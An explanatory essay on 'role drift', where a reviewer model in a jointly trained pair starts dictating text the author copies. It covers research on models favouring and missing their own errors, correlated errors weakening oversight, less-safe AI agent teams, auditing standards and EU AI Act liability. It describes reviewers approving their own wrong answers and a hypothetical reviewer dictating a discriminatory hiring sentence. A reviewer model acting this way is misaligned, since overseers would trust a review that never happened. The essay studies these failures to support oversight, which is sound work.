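When a reviewer takes over the writing, the content can improve while more errors get approved. Suppose, with invented figures, that an author gets 20 per cent of answers wrong and an independent reviewer misses a quarter of those errors, so 5 per cent of all answers are wrong and approved. If the reviewer writes the answers instead, it gets only 15 per cent wrong but misses 80 per cent of its own errors, so 12 per cent of all answers are wrong and approved.

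A takeover would instead reduce undetected errors if the reviewer's error rate multiplied by its miss rate fell below 5 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, this happens if the reviewer errs less than 6.25 per cent of the time or misses less than a third of its own errors. It would also happen if the author erred more than 48 per cent of the time, because the undetected error rate would then exceed 12 per cent even with the independent reviewer. Role drift is most likely when the reviewer is much better than the author, which is also when a takeover is most likely to reduce undetected errors.

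The example assumes that someone corrects or withholds the wrong answers the reviewer catches. If nobody acts on its objections, users receive every wrong answer, and the dictating reviewer is the better choice because 15 per cent of answers are wrong instead of 20 per cent.

### How well models judge their own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave early evidence that models favour their own writing. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, then compared their summaries with those of the other models and of people, and all three favoured their own. GPT-4 could recognize its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognized their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose or fell accordingly.

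Summaries have no single right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model that prefers its own is biased or judging well. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this objection to the early studies. A model that always writes better summaries than a much weaker rival would be right to prefer its own every time.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the problem by using tasks with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. The researchers looked at cases where exactly one answer was right. When the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer in mathematics, it was right about 97 per cent of the time. When its own answer was wrong, however, it still chose it in 86 per cent of cases. Longer reasoning before the verdict made this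 error less common. The 86 per cent is close to the invented miss rate of 80 per cent, although choosing between two answers is different from reviewing one.

A model may miss its own errors because of where the text appears in the conversation, or because it lacks the knowledge to recognise them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied the first cause. Models wrote software patches and rated them, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the patch arrived in a user message. In a new conversation, a working patch received a higher rating than a faulty one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 89 per cent when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same message, and to 92 per cent when it rated the patch one turn later. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation, and telling a model that it had written a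 patch made little difference.

In a review loop, the revision comes back to the reviewer as a user message, but the answer the reviewer dictated is still in its earlier turn. Starting a new conversation for each round should remove most of this bias. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias often disappeared when another model had written the patch. A test with ready-made drafts, such as the planted-error test described earlier, may therefore overestimate how reliably a reviewer judges text it dictated.

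Starting a new conversation doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a model's own turn or in a user message. Across 14 models without extended reasoning, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5 per cent lower when the error was in the model's own turn. But Tsui had planted those errors. When models were shown real errors they had previously made and failed to correct, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent.

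That is far worse than the near-perfect ratings in the patch experiment. The tasks, models and measures all differ, so it isn't clear which result is closer to what a dictating reviewer would do. A developer could find out by collecting the wrong answers a reviewer dictates and showing them to the same reviewer in new conversations.

The same weakness reduces what self-review adds to a system. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, using a measure called *verifier gain*:

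gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the invented example, if neither reviewer rejects a right answer, the independent reviewer approves 85 of every 100 answers, of which 80 are right. This raises the share of right answers from 80 to 94 per cent. The dictating reviewer approves 97, of which 85 are right, so the share rises only from 85 to just under 88 per cent. Lu and colleagues likewise found that gains in real models were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Better problem solvers were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second look adds little.

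### Different models, similar mistakes

Two models can share blind spots even if neither has copied from the other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

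Shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without a reference solution. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

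Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. Let p1 and p2 be the rates at which two checkers make an error, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both err together is

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

In the invented example, p1 is the author's error rate, 0.20, and p2 is the share of problems on which the reviewer would approve a wrong answer, 0.25. The slip-through rate is then 5 per cent plus 17.3 points multiplied by the correlation, ρ. The rate is 5 per cent with no correlation and reaches 12 per cent, the same as for the dictating reviewer, at a correlation of about 0.40.

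Real correlations can come close to that. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activations of 15 models. With one type of classifier, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. In the example, these values would give slip-through rates of 11.2 and 9.5 per cent. Mixing families helped even less in their data, where pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims and pairs from different families 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families both accepted slightly more false claims than pairs from the same family.

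Adding more reviewers helps less than you might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. For k judges with an average error correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its ten judges were worth 3.51. By the same formula, two models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 1.44 votes. When an author copies the reviewer's answer, the correlation is 1 and the pair is worth one vote.

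Drift destroys an independence that was already incomplete. Even before drift, a reviewer that a developer paid for from another company may have added less than half as much information as a fully independent vote.

### What auditors and software engineers require

The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants defines a *self-review threat* as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate earlier work on which they now rely. The threat also covers work by others in the same firm. Similarly, a reviewer model's independence is in doubt when it shares weights with the author model.

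For clients such as listed companies, the code bars audit firms from other services that might create a self-review threat to the audit. Auditors may still give advice on matters that arise during an audit, and even propose corrections to the accounts, as long as the client's management makes the decision and takes responsibility for it. Such a correction resembles the proposed repair in the coat problem, which falls between reviewing and writing. But an author that copies whatever it receives doesn't meet the code's condition, because nobody evaluates the correction before it enters the text.

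The code also prohibits audit fees that depend on the audit's outcome. A reviewer trained on revision success is rewarded in a similar way, although its reward depends on whether the answer is right and not directly on whether it approves the answer.

Software engineers use the IEEE 1012 standard to check that a system meets its requirements and suits its purpose. It divides the checkers' independence into three kinds. *Technical* independence means that the checkers did not help develop the system and that they form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use separate tools, or test any shared ones for errors that could mislead both sides. *Managerial* independence lets the checkers choose what to examine and report their findings without the developers' permission. *Financial* independence means the developers don't control the checkers' budget. The standard associates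 the strictest arrangement, which requires all three, with the most critical systems.

IEEE 1012 covers more of the problem than the self-review threat does. Its rule on shared tools addresses correlated errors, which can occur even if the reviewer wrote none of the text. Its managerial and financial rules address the checkers' incentives. A jointly trained reviewer lacks independent incentives from the start, since one reward shapes both models. If it also dictates the text, it no longer meets the technical requirement that a checker must not have worked on what it checks.

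### What a human overseer loses

A person who supervises such a system usually sees an answer with the reviewer's approval attached. After drift, the approval looks the same but no longer means that a second model examined the first one's work. It would also look the same if the reviewer had stopped judging but was not dictating answers, like the reviewer that accepted most finished wrong answers in Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

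People already tend to read too much into agreement between models. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Disagreement is useful too, because an overseer who can't read everything can concentrate on the cases where the models differ. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement exposed about 40 per cent of the more accurate checker's errors. If the author copies the reviewer's answers, the models stop disagreeing after the first critique, and the overseer loses this signal.

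The critiques also become less informative. A critique such as "The second step uses 10 per cent of the old price" identifies a flaw, and a supervisor who sees twenty like it can tell that the author has trouble with successive percentages and fix the cause. If the reviewer instead writes "The coat costs 198 euros", the supervisor learns only that the reviewer would give a different answer. The supervisor could still find the flaw by comparing the draft with the revision, but finding it was the reviewer's job.

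### When drift does no harm

Some developers have good reasons to accept a takeover. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is valid no matter which model supplied the key step. When a checker catches every wrong answer, the system that produces more right answers is better, with or without a takeover. Preventing drift can also hurt performance. Role Anchor lowered the planner's accuracy by 25 points, with no benefit to a developer who only wants correct answers.

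The reviewer may also be the better writer. Chen and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were generally better judges, and that strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. Protecting a weaker author's role by stopping such a model from supplying an answer would make the output worse.

A developer can accept the takeover openly by calling the reviewer a co-author and adding a new reviewer. This table extends the invented example. In it, the new reviewer misses a quarter of errors when there is no correlation. The right-hand column uses the average correlation of 0.26 between model families.

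| Writes the content | Reviews it | Content wrong | Errors approved, no correlation | Errors approved, correlation 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Reviewer | 20% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Reviewer | Same reviewer | 15% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Reviewer | New reviewer | 15% | 3.8% | 7.8% |

The last arrangement is better than the original in both columns. The harm in this example comes from having no one else to check the reviewer's writing. But if the new reviewer also learns from revision success, it may start dictating as well.

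The argument from outside checkers is strong but narrower than it seems. Automatic checkers make mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested several on answers that were equivalent to the right one but written differently. In the largest category, one checker rejected half of the answers, while another rejected 4.4 per cent. These false rejections waste good answers without letting bad ones through, but they show that the checkers also need to be tested. A program's tests also may not measure properties such as security or readability, so the reviewer's opinion still matters for those.

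Conditions can also change after training. Cao and colleagues argue that the designer should decide whether a system relies on its documents or a model's memory, rather than leaving that to the training reward. A reader that answers from memory may do well on today's questions, then give outdated answers once the documents change. A checker used only during training would not catch these errors because they appear after it has been removed.

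### Tasks with no checker

For many tasks no exact checker exists, and reviewing may be as hard as writing. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that some false claims are easy to catch because they break the rules of arithmetic or contradict a cited source, while others take the same expertise to detect as to answer the question correctly. A legal argument or a market forecast can contain many claims of the second kind. If the reviewer wrote them, the model that made a mistake also has to catch it.

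Measuring improvement on such tasks is also difficult, because the people who build a system often use models to score it. In *TriAdReview*, Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) had DeepSeek v4 Pro write technical documents and revise them after comments from two other models. DeepSeek v4 Pro's own scores showed a 10.1 per cent improvement over documents written without review, while scores from one of the reviewers showed a 2.7 per cent improvement, which was not statistically significant. Both scorers had helped produce the documents, so neither figure is an independent assessment.

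The same system shows how easily self-review can enter a design meant to prevent it. When the writer rejected a suggestion, a model outside the dispute was supposed to decide. But under the published rules, when DeepSeek v4 Pro rejected one reviewer's suggestions, it also decided the disputes over them.

The reviewers could also make a document worse. In requirements analysis, where the aim is to cover everything a system needs, they recommended cutting necessary parts, and the completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. No test of correctness would have caught this, since every remaining requirement could still be right.

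Creative work may contain no errors for a reviewer to find, but a reviewer that dictates text can make different authors' work more alike. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had three writer models comment on each other's science fiction stories, then revise their own without seeing the others' revisions. With a small Llama model, the stories scored 3.96 to 4.04 out of 5 on five criteria, compared with 3.43 to 3.73 when one teacher model advised all the writers. They also differed more from a collection of classic science fiction. Li and colleagues suggest that a single teacher's feedback leads writers towards similar revisions, but they did not measure how much text the writers copied, so dictation is only one possible cause. The judge of quality was again a model, GPT-4o.

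The argument that drift is harmless is therefore weakest on tasks like these. Calling the reviewer a co-author still helps, because it stops people from relying on a review that didn't happen, but someone else then has to review the work.

Part of that assessment is possible without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, typically 8 to 37 per cent of what two models agreed on was false, but contradictions alone could prove only 2 to 11 per cent false. The remaining errors were mostly consistent, so finding them would take someone with independent knowledge of the subject.

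## Who answers for the output

Suppose company A supplies an author model and company B a reviewer model. Company C trains them together and uses them to assess its job applicants. During training, both models receive a reward when the final assessment matches the decision C's recruiters made in the past.

One applicant has nine years of experience and took two years off to care for a parent. The author's draft recommends an interview. The reviewer replies, "Wrong recommendation. Write: 'The two-year gap suggests that she is unreliable. Do not interview.'" The author copies both sentences, and a recruiter who sees only the revision rejects her. When she complains, C checks its log, which contains her application, the final assessment and the name of A's model, which wrote the assessment.

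C would probably start by correcting the author model. But the author recommended an interview when it worked alone, so it needs little correction, and the reviewer will keep dictating what the author writes.

C's safety tests may have missed the problem for a similar reason. A common bias test gives a model pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as a career gap. The author would have passed this test if C ran it without any critiques. C may also have tested the reviewer only on how well it judged drafts, in which case nobody checked the text it supplied.

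The suppliers' claims about their models may also be out of date. B's documentation might describe a reviewer that points out errors and leaves the writing to its partner, and A's might report that its model rarely makes unfair judgements. Even if both claims were true on delivery, B's is false after C's training, and A's is of little use for assessing an author that copies another model's judgements.

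The complaint raises three questions, which can have different answers: which model caused the sentence, which company could have prevented it, and who is legally responsible.

### Which model caused the sentence

If C saved the critique, it can see that the sentence about the gap appears there and not in the draft. So the reviewer wrote the sentence first, but the author might have added it even without the critique.

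To find out, C can give the author the same application and draft again, replacing the critique with a neutral request to revise. Outputs vary from run to run, so C needs many repetitions with and without the critique. Suppose the harmful sentence appears in 90 of 100 revisions with the critique and 4 of 100 without it. If the critique never prevents the sentence, the share of harmful revisions that would not have happened without the critique is

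(0.90 − 0.04) / 0.90 ≈ 96 per cent.

Masking only the dictated words would show whether they, and not the rest of the critique, made the difference.

The critique did harm only because the author copied it, so C should also find out how training changed each model. It can do this by swapping in the versions from before joint training. These figures are invented too:

| Reviewer | Author | Revisions with the harmful sentence |
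|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 2% |
| After training | Before training | 30% |
| Before training | After training | 3% |
| After training | After training | 90% |

Training raised the rate by 88 points. Using only the trained reviewer raised it by 28 points, and using only the trained author raised it by 1. The other 59 points appeared only when both trained models were used together, with the author copying what the reviewer dictated.

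Any division of those 59 points between the models is a convention. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each model's effect over the two orders in which C could introduce the trained versions. It assigns 57.5 points to the reviewer and 30.5 to the author, which add up to 88 by construction. C's training produced both changes, so these figures don't mean that A is to blame for a third of the harm.

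Causes are even harder to separate when either model alone would have produced the error. C rewarded both models for matching past decisions, so the author might also have learned to penalize career gaps. In that case, removing the critique would not prevent the error, because the author would write the same sentence without it. Replacing the author with one that copies critiques but has not learned to penalize career gaps would not prevent it either, because the new author would copy the sentence from the reviewer.

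Each test seems to show that the model C removed or replaced was not responsible. The two contributions add up to zero when measured by removal. But if C starts with two harmless models and introduces one harmful model at a time, each raises the rate from zero to 100 per cent, and the contributions add up to 200 percentage points. C would have to correct both models to solve the problem. Such cases may be fairly common, since different models often make the same mistakes.

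### Which company could have prevented it

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of identifying who is morally responsible for the result of a decision when many officials contribute to it. He argued for judging officials individually, by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, rather than blaming only the person at the top or the whole group equally.

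Each company in the example has an excuse. A can say that its model recommended an interview, B can say that its model never wrote an assessment, and C can point to both suppliers' documentation. All of this may be true, but if everyone accepts these excuses, nobody is responsible for the output.

Of the three companies, C had the best chance of preventing the harm, because it chose the reward, trained both models and could have read every critique. A could have trained its model to question text it was told to insert, and B could have warned customers that training on final results might turn its reviewer into a writer, but neither could see what C's training did.

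Dividing work can also make it less likely that anyone checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies this in teams of AI agents and distinguishes two meanings of *diffusion of responsibility*. The first is that blame is hard to assign when several agents could each have prevented an outcome. The second, which the paper measures, is that agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team.

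In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both. The safety score was the share of cases it caught. The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, each responsible for a part of the program. All agents in a team used the same model.

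With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. In a second task, agents built a news recommender, and the score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other.

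The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows average gains over the ordinary team, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis safety score | News safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

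The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which described what the whole program had to achieve. Using both was the most reliable remedy, although it didn't fully close the gap on the news task.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review their work. They tried all three again with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, making every coder responsible for safety also failed to close the gap.

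To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the gap from 24.1 to 3.9 points on the sepsis task, but only from 12.4 to 10.4 on the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that less checking caused the gap. An earlier study, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also found that teams were better at business goals but less aligned across 12 tasks.

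These experiments involved neither role drift nor separate companies, but the three companies divide their work in a similar way if A tests the author, B tests the reviewer and nobody tests the pair. The equivalent of a safety lead would be one person at C with authority to change either model, change the reward or withdraw the system.

### Who is legally responsible

The European Union's AI Act assigns most duties to the companies that provide or use an AI system. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, in which a *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. Company C is both. Employment is one of the areas in which the Act treats AI systems as high-risk, so C would have both a provider's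 and a deployer's duties for a high-risk system.

The Act mostly treats what happens between the author and reviewer as an internal matter for C. The European Commission explains that a model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Here the two models and the software connecting them form one system.

C would probably still be the provider if A had sold it a complete system. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

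Retraining could also make C the provider of a new general-purpose model, with further duties. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, describes an indicative threshold: one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Joint training would usually need far less. But a reviewer can start dictating the output within a few hundred training steps, so the computing power used in retraining is a poor guide to whether a model still does its original job.

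**Suppliers.** The Act affects A and B mainly through their contracts with C. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added AI models to the list of supplied parts and made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. The rule doesn't specifically require B to check whether its reviewer still reviews after C has trained it, but C could ask for the contract to include help with such a check.

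Some writers doubt that the law's categories fit these arrangements. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's roles allow for. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for a law journal's blog, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while real systems combine agents from different companies. Responsibility is relatively easy to assign in the example here because C assembled the system and trained both models. It would be harder if A and B ran their models as separate services and updated them without telling C.

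In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes allocating duties by principles that include control and foreseeability. Both principles favor assigning duties to C, because it controlled the training and could have learned from published research that such training might cause role drift.

*Article 12*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems and doesn't mention messages between components, so its wording doesn't settle whether C must log them. C could argue that recording applications and final assessments is enough. A regulator could reply that such a log doesn't help anyone find the source of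 a discriminatory sentence.

Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't require that these people see the critiques. A recruiter could notice the unfair sentence in the final assessment and overrule it, which would protect the applicant. But without the critique, the recruiter couldn't tell which model had written the sentence.

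C might train the models again after it starts using the system. This retraining is a *substantial modification* if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. The system may then need a new assessment. Role drift could meet this definition, but only if it happens after the system's launch.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The July amendment moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment doesn't specify whether another round of training counts as a significant change of design.

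The Act also doesn't decide who should compensate the applicant. That depends on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

### Records that would settle authorship

C could answer most of the factual questions about the complaint if it kept these records:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every draft, critique and revision, in order | Which model first wrote the sentence |
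| The version, prompt and settings of each model | Whether the sentence reappears without the critique |
| Copies of both models from before joint training | How training changed each of them |
| The reward, the training data, and which models learned and for how long | Why dictation paid, and who made that possible |
| Role tests from before training and after every training run | When the reviewer began to dictate |

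For the role tests, C could use the minimal test set outlined earlier for deployed systems.

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A million critiques of 768 tokens each, the limit Xie and colleagues used, would take up about 3 gigabytes, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 at two bytes per parameter. Privacy is a harder problem because critiques of job applications contain personal data, so C would need to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

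The Act requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. A complaint may reach C later than that. A saved critique is also much less useful if the models that produced and read it no longer exist, so C should keep each version of the models for as long as it keeps the logs. If A or B hosts a model and C can't copy it, the contract should require the supplier to preserve old versions and announce updates.

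Suppose C ran the role tests when the models arrived and after each of four rounds of training. The reviewer supplied text for 3 per cent of wrong drafts on arrival, and for 4, 5, 38 and 61 per cent after the successive rounds. B's description of its model was accurate on delivery, and the reviewer began to take over the writing in the third round. If C had these results before it assessed its first applicant, it would have little basis for blaming either supplier.
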